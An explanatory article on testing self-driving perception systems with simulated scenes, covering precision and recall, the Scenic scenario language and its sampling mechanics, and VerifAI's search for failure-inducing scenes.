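# Testing autonomous-driving perception with scene graphs and simulators, and the limits set by real-world visual variability

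## What is perception testing with generated scenes?

Perception testing with generated scenes is a way to check the part of a self-driving vehicle that interprets sensor data. An engineer writes a structured description of a traffic scene, a simulator turns it into an image, and the perception system processes that image instead of one from a real camera. Because the description specifies where every car is, a program can mark the system's answer right or wrong without a person looking at the image.

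*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a typical driving system into four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception uses those data to describe the vehicle's position, the lanes, the state of the traffic light and nearby objects, such as "car, 20 m ahead". Planning uses this description to choose a trajectory, and control issues the steering and braking commands. If perception misses a pedestrian, the plan therefore doesn't account for that pedestrian. Some newer designs, known as end-to-end, merge perception, planning and control into a single module that maps sensor data directly to commands.

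Neural networks do most of the detection, and engineers usually test or improve them by gathering more data from the road. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a programming language for describing traffic scenes, explains why this is slow. Someone must label each recorded image correctly before it can be used for testing, which for a car detector means drawing a box around every car. Some events, such as crashes, are so rare that recording enough of them may be difficult or impossible. Even after a fleet has recorded an event, someone has to find it in the archive. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus with its stop sign extended, behaviour that led the US National Transportation Safety Board to investigate the robotaxi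 company Waymo. Annotations in driving datasets typically leave out whether a bus has its sign extended, and searching the video manually is too expensive. In a simulator, once an engineer can express a condition, the computer can produce as many instances of it as the test needs, however rare it is on the road.

### One test in four steps

In the Scenic experiments, Fremont and colleagues tested squeezeDet, a neural network for finding objects in road images, after training it on 4,000 generated images.

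1. The description specified one car, seen from behind at a slight angle. It gave values for the car's position, heading, model and colour, and for the time of day and the weather.
2. The video game Grand Theft Auto V served as the renderer. A plugin called the game's internal functions to create the car, place the camera and set the clock and the weather, and then captured the frame.
3. SqueezeDet processed the frame and returned a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. It reported three cars.
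4. A program compared those boxes with the correct one, which followed from the description. There was one car.

Step 4 needs no human labeller. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) that a generator that places a car at a chosen spot also has the car's location and size, and can work out the correct box from them. The Scenic experiments still needed some manual work. The game offers no explicit map, so Fremont and colleagues derived the roads from a bird's-eye picture of the game world, and they had to remove by hand the images in which cars had landed on pavements or central reservations.

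The comparison needs a rule for when a reported box matches a real car. The common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A reported box counts as a detection if its IoU with the correct box exceeds 0.5. This is stricter than it sounds, because two boxes of equal size fail to match if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, which gives an IoU of exactly 0.5.

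Two numbers then sum up the result for an image:

precision = tp / (tp + fp)

recall = tp / (tp + fn)

Here tp (true positives) is the number of correct detections, fp (false positives) is the number of reported boxes that match no real car, and fn (false negatives) is the number of real cars the detector missed. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars the detector found. When the detector reported one car as three, one box matched the car and two did not, so tp = 1, fp = 2 and fn = 0, which gives a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1.

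A network can also make the opposite error and miss a car. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a toolkit that searches for scenes in which a system fails, shows a generated road image with two cars, of which the network detected only one. If the box for that car fits, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. Both measures are needed to catch both kinds of error.

A tester also has to set a threshold for calling an image a failure. In their 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues counted an image as misclassified if its precision or recall fell below 0.75. They called such an image a counterexample, meaning a test case that violates the stated requirement. Under this rule, an image of three cars passes if the detector finds all three and adds a phantom car, because precision is exactly 3/4, but it fails if the detector misses one car, because recall drops to 2/3. For a whole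 test set, testers usually report precision and recall averaged over its images.

### Single images and closed loops

Precision and recall count bounding boxes, so a missed car five metres ahead weighs the same as one near the horizon, although only the nearer one is likely to cause a collision. A test on single images cannot by itself show this difference in risk, because the detector's output does not affect the next image, which is generated from the next scene description.

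In a closed-loop test, the perception system's output affects the views it receives next. The simulator renders a view, the perception system outputs a description of what is in it, the planner and controller use that description to move the simulated vehicle, and the simulator renders the view from the new position. The system under test is the whole vehicle, and the requirement is about how it drives.

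In the VerifAI paper, for example, Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car approaching a lane blocked by a disabled vehicle and traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and when the estimate fell below 15 metres, the controller started a lane change. The car had to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot while changing lanes. In one failing run, the disabled vehicle behind the cones was orange. The network missed the cones, the lane change began too late, and the car crashed into the disabled vehicle.

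A single-image test on a frame from that run would have recorded some missed cones as a recall below 1, without showing how much they mattered. The closed-loop run shows the harm, but its cause is harder to identify because the search also varied the car's cruising speed and reaction time. The crash resulted from the combination of scene, network and controller, and the same miss at a lower speed might have been harmless.

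Dreossi and colleagues also prefer the closed loop because they think a formal specification of correct perception is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write. Their reason is that nobody can define in terms of pixels what a car looks like. A driving rule such as "keep this far from the cones", by contrast, is easy to write down. Generated images reduce the difficulty because their labels supply the right answer for each image, even without a general definition. The difficulty remains for end-to-end systems that output only steering and braking commands. These systems produce no list of cars to compare with the labels, so the tester has to check their driving instead.

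### Scenes, scenarios and what a description contains

Engineers in this field mostly follow definitions by Ulbrich and colleagues, which *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) quotes. A scene is a snapshot of the environment, including the scenery, the movable objects, the actors and observers, and the relationships among them. A scenario is the development from one scene to the next over a span of time. According to *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026), the safety standard ISO 21448 has adopted this sense of "scenario". Ulbrich and colleagues add that a scene can be represented completely only in a simulated world, while in the real world its representation is partial, uncertain and tied to an observer's viewpoint.

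The Scenic paper uses "scenario" differently, to mean a probability distribution over scenes, with no passage of time required. To cover both uses, a scenario can be defined as a set of scenes, or of their developments over time, usually with a probability distribution over the set. A scenario program is code that defines such a set and lets a computer draw concrete scenes from it. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) follows Menzel and colleagues in classifying scenarios by level of detail. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "The car drives at high speed on a straight road." A logical scenario gives a range and perhaps a distribution, such as "The car drives at between 10 and 20 m/s." A concrete scenario gives a specific value, such as "The car drives at 15 m/s," and is the only kind definite enough to simulate.

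The ego vehicle is the one that carries the sensors. A Scenic program must define it, and the image always shows the view from it.

The variables that a description sets span a semantic feature space. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists what a point in this space may contain: the positions and orientations of objects, their colours and textures, the pose of the camera, the lighting, the time of day, the weather and the background. The space is useful because it has far fewer dimensions than the images themselves. A colour image at 1242 × 375 pixels, the resolution of the widely used KITTI driving dataset, consists of about 1.4 million numbers, and nearly all settings of those numbers are meaningless noise. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for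 Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) used three variables: a car's sideways position, its distance, and the contrast of the picture. A computer can cover a three-dimensional space fairly evenly, which it cannot do with 1.4 million dimensions.

The renderer has to use its assets to fill in whatever the description leaves out. Assets are the stored 3D shapes, textures and maps (or, in simpler tools, pictures) from which it builds an image. The generator in the 2018 paper by Dreossi and colleagues pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads, using a library of 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. The Scenic experiments used 13 car models and 14 types of weather from Grand Theft Auto V. A Scenic program could choose among those cars and repaint them, but could not change their shapes.

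### Two meanings of "scene graph"

In computer graphics, a scene graph is the data structure a program uses to draw a frame. *Project Elements* (2023) describes it as a hierarchy that holds everything needed to reproduce the scene, including geometry, materials, camera and lights, with each node inheriting properties from the nodes above it. For example, a wheel is below its car in the hierarchy, so it moves when the car moves. *Meta-Sim2* (2020), a paper on generating synthetic training data, uses graphs of this kind. Each node gives an object's 3D asset and pose, and rendering the graph produces both the pixels and the labels.

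Research on scene understanding also uses "scene graph" to mean a graph of semantic relations, and most of the testing methods here use the term in this sense. The nodes are objects and lanes, and the labelled edges are relations such as "car near pedestrian" or "ego in middle lane". According to *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026), these graphs began as formal representations of images, so they originally described existing pictures, whereas the graphics structure is used to produce them. A semantic graph is too unspecific to render as it stands. In the software that Ramdhan and colleagues build on, "near" covers every distance from 18 up to 30 metres, and the basic relations don't specify the car's colour or model. This is useful for testing because one graph can represent many scenes. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) goes further by putting permitted ranges in the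 graph itself, such as an obstacle at most 20 metres from the ego vehicle.

The two definitions partly overlap. The 3D scene graphs that Rotondi and colleagues survey tie each node to a region of a metric map, and their nodes can include shapes and materials as well as names.

Scenic belongs in neither category. It describes objects and relations in code. For example, a line can state that a car stands half a metre to the left of the kerb. When the program runs, Scenic converts the relation into a position and a heading, and outputs a list of objects with a value for every property. Other software can compute a graph of relations from that list, but Scenic itself is not a scene-graph format.

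### Notation

Let s be a description, a point in the semantic feature space, and let R be a renderer together with its fixed assets. The generated image is x = R(s), and a detector F returns the output F(x). Jain and colleagues write θ instead of s and let R stand for either a renderer or a real camera. We separate the two here to compare simulation with reality. Let I(s) be the set of all photographs that the ego vehicle's camera could take of real scenes that s correctly describes. A simulated test examines F at R(s), but the vehicle's safety depends on how F behaves across I(s).

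I(s) is far larger than the set of images R produces from s. Given s and its assets, R returns one image, or a few that differ slightly if the renderer adds random noise. If s specifies a red family car 20 metres ahead, facing away, on a dry road at noon, the photographs that fit include every make of red family car, clean or caked in mud, with a ladder on the roof or a cracked tail light, on fresh asphalt or on patches, with the sun glaring off the rear window or hidden behind a tree. None of these details is in s. A tester can add variables to s, and often should, but a new variable can only select among things R can draw. The library of 36 cars and 35 backgrounds allows 1,260 pairings for a picture with one car. Position and brightness can vary without limit, but every picture still shows one of the same 36 cars. In the 2017 paper by Dreossi and colleagues, the generating function maps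 descriptions to a subset of the possible images. Some real appearances lie outside that subset for every setting of s, and if the detector fails only on those, no test in that simulator will reveal the failure.

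## How does a Scenic program generate test scenes?

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, meaning that its programs can contain random choices, so one short program can generate many different scenes. Scattering cars at random is easier, but with a dozen cars, most of the results are useless because some cars face sideways and others overlap. Scenic lets an engineer exclude such scenes and leave the remaining details to chance.

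Fremont and colleagues explain the language through several small examples, among them a badly parked car seen from another car on the road. With minor changes to names and notation, the program is:

```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *
ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
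```

Distances are in metres, and "curb" is the American spelling of "kerb".

### The parked car, line by line

The first line loads a library for Grand Theft Auto V. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so the library supplies everything specific to the game, including the class `Car`, the regions `road` and `curb`, and the vector field `roadDirection`. A region is a set of points. A vector field assigns a direction to every point, in this case the direction of traffic. Fremont and colleagues estimated the field from their picture of the game world. For each point on a kerb, they found the nearest point on the opposite kerb and assumed that traffic flows at right angles to the line between the two.

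`ego = Car` creates the car that carries the camera. The line gives no position, heading or model, so Scenic uses the default values from the class, a template for objects of one kind. These place the car at a random point on a road, facing the way traffic flows there. Scenic picks one of the library's 13 models with equal probability and chooses the colour according to statistics on real car colours. The model determines the car's width and length. Scenic evaluates the defaults afresh for every object, so two cars created this way will usually differ.

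The third line picks a place at the kerb. `visible curb` is the part of the kerb in the ego vehicle's view, which this library defines as a sector 80 degrees wide and 30 metres deep. `on` selects a point there, with all points equally likely. An `OrientedPoint` has a heading as well as a position, and here the heading comes from the direction of traffic stored in the region `curb`. The heading determines which side counts as "left of" the point.

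`Uniform(-1, 1)` picks one of the two values −1 and 1, while `Range(10, 20)` picks any number between 10 and 20. Their product is an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to one side or the other. `Range(-20, 20)` would be shorter, but it would place half the cars within 10 degrees of straight, so they would be only slightly misaligned. The variable `tilt` holds a single draw, so a second parked car that used it would stand at the same angle as the first. A programmer who wants independent values has to request new draws.

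The last statement creates the parked car with specifiers, phrases that each determine one or more properties of an object. The first specifier, `left of spot by 0.5`, leaves half a metre between the kerb and the car's right side. In the second, `relative to roadDirection` is needed because Scenic otherwise measures angles from north. On a road running east, a car with the heading `tilt` alone would be almost perpendicular to the lane.

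### How Scenic resolves the specifiers

Scenic stores a car's position as the position of its centre, so to place a car "half a metre left of the kerb" it needs the car's width, which depends on the model. The centre of a car 1.8 metres wide must lie 1.4 metres from the kerb, and the centre of a bus 2.5 metres wide must lie 1.75 metres away. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer would sample the model first, calculate the centre from its width and then use the model again when creating the car. In Scenic, the programmer only has to add `with model BUS` to the statement, before or after the other specifiers, and the gap remains half a metre.

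For the parked car, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Scenic collects the properties that the specifiers determine. `left of spot` determines the position. It also sets the heading to that of `spot`, but Scenic's *Specifiers Reference* classes this heading as optional, so it applies only if no other specifier sets one. Here `facing` does. If two specifiers both set the same property non-optionally, Scenic reports an error.
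2. The class supplies defaults for everything still open, such as the model, the colour and the width. Its default position and heading play no part, because the specifiers have replaced them.
3. Scenic builds a graph with an arrow from each property to the properties that depend on it. The arrows run from model to width, from width to position, and from position to heading. The last arrow is there because `roadDirection` differs from point to point.
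4. If the arrows form a circle, no valid order exists and Scenic rejects the program.
5. Otherwise it sorts the properties so that each one comes after everything it depends on, and evaluates them in that order.

A small change to the parked-car program can create a circular dependency. In `Car left of (0, 0), facing roadDirection`, the point `(0, 0)` has no heading, so Scenic would need the new car's heading to determine which way is left. But that heading depends on the road direction at the car's position, so Scenic would need the position first. The parked-car program avoids this because `spot` already has a heading.

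### Requirements and rejected scenes

Scenic never outputs a scene in which the two cars overlap, even though the program contains no explicit rule against it. Three requirements apply by default: every object must lie inside the permitted area (the road, in these experiments), no two objects may intersect, and every object must be visible from the ego vehicle. A programmer can switch some of these off for a particular object and can add others, such as `require (distance to parked) < 10` to test only nearby cars.

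Scenic enforces requirements by rejection sampling. It draws a value for every random choice, works out the scene and checks the requirements. If the scene breaks one, Scenic discards it and draws again. This happens before the simulator renders anything, so a rejected scene wastes little computation. Scenic can draw repeatedly because it first records each random value as a distribution and draws numbers only when the user requests a scene. For static scenes, Fremont and colleagues also forbid `if` statements that depend on random values, which lets Scenic analyse the program's geometry in advance and sample more efficiently.

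Without its requirements, a Scenic program defines a distribution P(s) over scenes s. If A is the set of scenes that meet every requirement, Scenic samples from the conditional distribution P(s | A). For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, the accepted values are uniform between 0.5 and 1.

Conditioning can also change a distribution in ways that are hard to see in the code. Suppose the permitted area ends exactly at the kerb and the parked car is 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long. Scenic puts the car's centre 1.4 metres from the kerb whatever the angle, and turning the car about that centre swings one corner towards the kerb. At 10 degrees that corner is about 12 centimetres short of the kerb, but at 20 degrees it would be about 20 centimetres over. Scenic would reject every angle above roughly 13.5 degrees. Longer cars would be rejected at smaller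 angles, so they would also appear in fewer accepted scenes than their equal shares in the library suggest. To find out what a program covers, a tester should therefore look at the scenes it outputs as well as the ranges in its code.

The cost depends on the fraction p of draws that are valid. Let E be the expected number of draws for one scene. The first draw always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the process starts again, so

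E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If one draw in 300 is valid, Scenic needs 300 draws per scene on average. Some scenes will take many more, and if the requirements contradict each other, the sampling would never end. The first version of Scenic therefore stops after 2,000 attempts by default. If one draw in 300 is valid, the chance of 2,000 failures in a row is (299/300)^2000, or about 0.13%, so about one request in 800 would return no scene.

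Combining several demanding requirements makes the sampler discard far more draws. If two independent conditions each hold in one draw out of 300, both hold in only one out of 90,000. It is often better to build a condition into how an object is placed. The parked-car program chooses a point on the kerb directly, whereas a program that placed cars anywhere on the road and then required them to be half a metre from the kerb would discard nearly every draw. In another example, Fremont and colleagues write `Car visible`, although visibility is already required by default, to guide the sampler to the right part of the map.

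### Pruning the space before sampling

Scenic can also rule out parts of the map before it draws any scenes. Suppose this removes two thirds of the space, measured by probability, but no valid scenes. The share of valid scenes then triples, so p rises from 1/300 to 1/100 and the expected number of draws falls from 300 to 100. The chance of exhausting the 2,000 attempts falls to about two in a billion. The accepted scenes keep the same distribution because Scenic removes only scenes it would have rejected.

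The simplest technique uses containment. If a car must lie entirely on the road, its centre must be at least half the car's width from either edge. For a car 1.8 metres wide on a road 7 metres wide, this confines the centre to the middle 5.2 metres.

Scenic can also prune by orientation. The map divides the roads into polygons, each with a constant traffic direction. Suppose a program requires another car within 30 metres that is travelling at right angles to the ego vehicle. This is possible only where another polygon with a suitable direction lies within 30 metres. For each polygon, Scenic finds the others with suitable directions, expands them by the maximum distance and keeps only the parts of the original polygon that they overlap. This removes long stretches of road without a side street. If the program lets cars deviate slightly from the direction of traffic, Scenic allows for that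 when it compares directions.

Scenic can prune by size when a scene contains a group of cars. One example by Fremont and colleagues describes bumper-to-bumper traffic in three lanes 3.5 metres apart, which needs a minimum width of road. A polygon narrower than this cannot hold the whole group, so at least one car must be in a neighbouring polygon. Scenic therefore keeps only the parts of a narrow polygon that are close enough to another polygon, given the maximum distance between cars in the group.

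Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds, and that pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. These figures come from their own programs, and a program with unusual requirements could take far longer. The researchers suggest Markov chain Monte Carlo as an alternative but did not try it. This method moves from one candidate to a similar one instead of starting afresh.

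### Soft requirements and mutation

A soft requirement expresses a condition that should hold in many scenes but not necessarily all. For example, `require[0.5] (distance to parked) < 10` is meant to ensure that the condition holds with probability at least 0.5. Scenic enforces the requirement with probability 0.5 and ignores it otherwise.

This works if Scenic randomly decides once per scene whether to enforce the requirement, but it can fail if Scenic decides again at every attempt. Suppose the parked car is within 10 metres in one draw out of ten. If Scenic decides once per scene and then draws until it succeeds, half the scenes are certain to have a close car, and so does a tenth of the other half, for a total of 55%. If it decides again at every attempt, then on average it enforces the requirement in ten out of 20 attempts, and only one of those ten is accepted. The other ten are all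 accepted, and one of them has a close car. That leaves two close cars among 11 accepted scenes, or about 18%, far below the intended half.

Under the formal rules given by Fremont and colleagues, Scenic makes the choice within each run of the program and discards runs that break a requirement. Read literally, these rules lead to the 18%, although the paper claims the full guarantee. Scenic's documentation page *Scene Generation* points to the safer procedure, since it lists deciding which requirements to enforce as the first step for each sample, before Scenic draws the other values. As long as later attempts at the same scene keep that decision, the condition holds with at least the stated probability. Even then, a small batch of images can contain fewer close cars than that probability suggests.

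Mutation varies a scene without rewriting it. The statement `mutate parked` adds normally distributed noise to the car's position and heading, with default standard deviations of 1 metre and 5 degrees. Scenic adds the noise after it has resolved the specifiers and before it checks the requirements. A mutated car therefore cannot overlap another, but it can easily end up more or less than the specified half metre from the kerb.

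Mutation is more useful when a program describes a single fixed scene. Fremont and colleagues applied it to the image in which squeezeDet had reported one car as three. Their program specified the car's exact position, heading, model and colour, and set the time to noon and the weather to sunny. Adding the word `mutate` made the program generate slight variations of the scene, which helped them look for the cause of the error.

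### Where the language stops

A tester who wants the parked car on a rainy night can add two lines:

```
param weather = 'RAIN'
param time = 0
```

Both are global parameters with no built-in meaning in Scenic. Scenic includes their values in the finished scene, and the plugin passes them to the game, which renders the rain itself. A program can put a distribution on the weather so that, for example, a third of the scenes are wet. But the program cannot require headlights to reflect off the wet road beside the parked car, because nothing in it represents a reflection.

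The same boundary explains why a program can change the color of the game's cars but not their shape. Fremont and colleagues describe the language as mainly concerned with geometry and leave rendering details to the simulator. In the notation introduced earlier, a Scenic program defines a distribution over descriptions s, and the renderer R that turns s into an image is not part of the program.

Early versions of Scenic count an object as visible if its bounding box reaches into the ego vehicle's sector of view, even if a building hides it. By default, they require every object to be visible, but this check can accept a car that doesn't appear in the image.

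### Scenes that change over time

The 2019 language describes still scenes, which are enough for testing a detector on single images. For closed-loop tests the other vehicles have to move, and in 2020 Fremont and colleagues extended Scenic with behaviours, functions that run during a simulation and issue actions such as steering or braking. One of their examples is a badly parked car that pulls out as the ego vehicle approaches. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) also contains a program for this case. A simple version of the behaviour is:

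```
behavior PullOut(trigger=15):
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

The car waits until the ego vehicle is within 15 metres, then starts to follow the lane using a behaviour from Scenic's driving library. At each time step, Scenic collects the actions of all the vehicles and sends them to the simulator, which advances by one step and returns the new positions and speeds. The program defines a starting scene and a policy (a rule that selects actions based on what has happened so far) rather than a trajectory, and the simulator's physics determines the path. Two simulators with different physics can therefore produce different motion from the same starting scene and policy.

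Interrupts let engineers reuse a behaviour in a more complicated setting. For example, a car can follow its lane, brake whenever an object comes within 5 metres, and then resume where it left off. Engineers can also reuse whole scenarios. A program can run two copies of a parked-car scenario with different gaps from the kerb, or choose at random between a parked car, a jaywalker and a driver running a red light. When the choice is random, Scenic chooses only from the scenarios that fit the current location, so it won't select a parked car on a road without a shoulder.

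Requirements can now refer to time. `require always` means a condition must hold at every step, and `require eventually` means it must hold at some step. If a simulation breaks such a requirement, Scenic discards it and starts another. Rejection therefore takes much more computing time, because each failure wastes part or all of a simulation. To reduce this waste, the extended version adds a fourth pruning technique, based on reachability. If a car must enter a junction within 4 seconds and cannot exceed 15 metres per second, it has to start within 60 metres of the junction, so Scenic can exclude all starting points farther away.

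### Solid shapes and hidden cars in Scenic 3

Up to version 2, Scenic worked in two dimensions and treated every object as a rectangle. This suits cars on a flat road, but it fails for a chair pushed under a table, since the two rectangles overlap and Scenic would reject the scene as a collision. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, replaced the rectangles with three-dimensional meshes, surfaces made of many small triangles, which Scenic 3 uses to check for collisions. Exact calculations with meshes are slow, so Scenic 3 first tries quicker tests that settle the simple cases, which can make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

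The third dimension also required a change to the specifiers. Suppose one car should be 10 metres ahead of another on an uneven mountain road. Using `ahead of` alone gives the right distance but puts the car partly inside the slope. The `on` specifier places it on the road surface but doesn't control the distance. In Scenic 2, combining the two is an error because both set the position. Scenic 3 lets `on` modify a position that another specifier has already set, by projecting it down onto the road surface. When specifiers set the same property, such as orientation, to different values, numerical priorities determine which one applies.

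For perception tests, the treatment of hidden objects matters more. Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewing object and counts another object as visible only if a ray reaches it without first hitting something else. Vin and colleagues demonstrate this at a junction where the ego vehicle must give way to a crossing car. Buildings stand in random positions along the side road, and the most demanding cases are those in which the crossing car stays hidden until it is close. One line selects them:

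```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

The word `until` comes from linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about sequences of events. Scenic 3 supports this notation in full, and some requirements that took an eight-line function in Scenic 2 now fit in a single statement. The visibility check also improves the labels. Scenic 2 would have labelled the crossing car as visible while it was still behind a building, and the test would have counted a false negative against a detector that correctly reported nothing. Vin and colleagues note that earlier users had to remove such images by hand.

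However, ray tracing checks only geometry. A ray from the camera reaches a dark car in fog at midnight just as it reaches a white one at noon, so a car that is "visible" in Scenic may still be impossible to make out in the rendered image.

### Simulators and current use

Connecting Scenic to a simulator requires a library that describes the simulator's object types and the layout of its world, and an interface that converts Scenic's output into the simulator's format. For moving scenes, the interface must also send the state of the simulation back to Scenic at every step. Scenic's developers have built these connections for the driving simulators CARLA and LGSVL, the robotics simulator Webots, the flight simulator X-Plane and the game Grand Theft Auto V. *GzScenic* (2021) added one for Gazebo, another robotics simulator.

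A program written for Grand Theft Auto V depends on that game's library. To avoid this, Fremont and colleagues added a general driving library that reads road maps in standard formats and provides cars, pedestrians and common behaviours that are not tied to one simulator. They ran the same program in CARLA and LGSVL. The relations between the objects stay the same, but each simulator draws the cars and streets with its own assets, so a detector may pass in one and fail in the other.

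Scenic is still used, particularly with CARLA, whose documentation includes a guide to running Scenic programs on its Unreal Engine 5 version. In *David vs. Goliath* (2025), language models of different sizes write Scenic programs in place of an engineer.

Fremont and colleagues also want Scenic programs to support mathematical proof. A program combined with a model of the vehicle completely describes the vehicle and its surroundings, so in principle one could prove that a requirement holds with high probability under the program's distribution. In a dynamic scenario, however, the physics is computed by the simulator, which Scenic treats as a black box, so the program alone does not contain enough information for such a proof. Compositional verification would divide the task by deriving a guarantee for the whole system from separate guarantees for its parts. But the guarantee for the perception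 system would still have to cover the images it receives, which a Scenic program does not define. A tester who samples scenes and runs them does not need a proof, but learns only about the scenes in the sample.

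## How does VerifAI search for scenes that cause failures?

Scenic draws each scene without regard to how the system under test handled the previous ones. This is slow when failures are rare, because a closed-loop simulation can take a minute or more. VerifAI, an open-source Python toolkit, takes a Scenic program or a plain list of variables and ranges as its input and searches that space for failures. Engineers call such a search falsification. It runs as a loop:

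1. A sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, for example a set of positions, a colour and a speed.
2. VerifAI sends these values to a simulator, which runs the scene with the system under test in control and returns a trajectory, the record of where everything was at each time step.
3. A small program called a monitor turns the trajectory into a score for the requirement.
4. VerifAI records the point and its score, in an error table if the run violated the requirement and in a safe table if it did not.
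5. The sampler picks the next point, and some samplers use the earlier scores to choose it.

The search loop ends after a set number of simulations or a set amount of time. VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so it can work with any simulator that accepts a configuration and returns a trajectory.

### Scene variables and whole-vehicle requirements

Each failure found by searching the semantic feature space comes with a description of the scene. A search could instead alter the pixels of an image directly. Tiny pixel changes can fool a neural network, but they often match nothing that could happen on a road, so they give an engineer little to look for.

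This helped in a study of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. TaxiNet performed erratically on clear afternoons. When the researchers compared images from different hours, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture after noon. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the flight simulator, and the erratic performance disappeared.

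Since a rule about pixels is hard to write, VerifAI usually checks a rule for the whole vehicle. An aircraft steered using TaxiNet, for instance, had to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. To find the cause of the failures, Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's position estimates with the true values and reran the failing cases. Every run then met the requirement, so the failures came from the network's estimates rather than the steering controller.

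### Turning a requirement into a score

Metric temporal logic is a formal notation for requirements about what happens over time. For a scene in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote:

G(dist > 2.5 m)

The G stands for "globally" and means that the condition must hold at every moment, so the formula reads "the distance is always above 2.5 metres". This distance is from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead violates the formula only when their centre is within 0.4 metres of the bumper. The side of the car is 0.95 metres from its centre, so a pedestrian whose centre is 2.4 metres to the side of the car's centre also violates the formula, despite being 1.45 metres from the car's side.

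A plain true or false would hide how close a run came to failing. VerifAI therefore computes a number called the robustness, written ρ, which is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. For this formula, ρ is the smallest margin over the whole run:

ρ = minimum over time of (dist − 2.5)

Suppose a simulator records distances of 6.0, 3.1 and 2.2 metres. Measured against a 2.5-metre threshold, the margins are 3.5, 0.6 and −0.3 metres. The smallest margin gives ρ = −0.3, so the run fails by 30 centimetres. If the last distance were 2.7 metres, ρ would be 0.2 and the run would pass narrowly. Seshia, a co-author of the VerifAI paper, describes falsification as an optimisation problem in which the aim is to push ρ below zero.

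Other requirements are scored similarly, with "always" taking the minimum over time and "eventually" taking the maximum. In many TaxiNet runs, the aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres at some point in the first 10 seconds, then stay there. The score is the highest value, over all starting moments in those 10 seconds, of the worst margin from that moment to the end. Starting later leaves fewer readings that could be bad, so the score equals the worst margin from the tenth second on.

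The score is less informative when it shows only whether a test passed or failed. In the version of the squeezeDet test in VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, the monitor returns only whether the network classified the image correctly. A sampler can learn from this where failures occur, but not which correct classifications were nearly wrong.

### Passive and active samplers

Passive samplers choose points without looking at the scores. The simplest draws values at random, which leaves clusters and gaps, especially in a small sample. A Halton sequence fills the space more evenly. Take two variables from the example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage*, a cruising speed from 10 to 20 and a reaction time from 0.7 to 1.0. The sampler proceeds as follows:

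1. It numbers the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.
2. For the speed, it writes each number in base 2 and mirrors the digits behind the point. The numbers 1, 10, 11 and 100 become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, which are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8.
3. For the reaction time, it does the same in base 3 and gets 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9.
4. It stretches these fractions to the two ranges. The first four points are (15, 0.80), (12.5, 0.90), (17.5, 0.73) and (11.25, 0.83).

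Each new speed falls into a gap left by the earlier ones, and using a different base for each variable keeps the two from rising and falling together.

Active samplers use the scores. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each variable into equal intervals, or buckets, and gives each bucket a probability:

1. At the start, all buckets of a variable are equally likely.
2. The sampler draws one bucket for each variable and then a random value inside it.
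3. VerifAI simulates the scene and scores it.
4. If the run fails, the sampler raises the probability of the buckets it has just used and lowers the others.
5. It draws again from the changed probabilities.

Suppose a variable has four buckets at 25% each, and every failure reduces all four shares by a tenth, then adds 10 percentage points to the bucket that produced it. After one failure in the fourth bucket, its share is 0.9 × 25% + 10%, or 32.5%. After ten failures there and none elsewhere, it is about 74%. The sampler then finds failures quickly, but it seldom tries the other buckets, and a few chance failures early on can determine which bucket it favors. Because each variable has its own buckets, the sampler also cannot represent a pattern such as "fast cars with slow reactions, or slow cars with quick ones", and would try fast cars with quick reactions just as often.

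Bayesian optimisation, another active method, fits a statistical model of the score across the space. The model gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every untested point, and the sampler chooses a point where the score may be low, either because the estimate is low or because the uncertainty is high. This suits slow simulators because the extra calculation takes little time compared with a wasted run.

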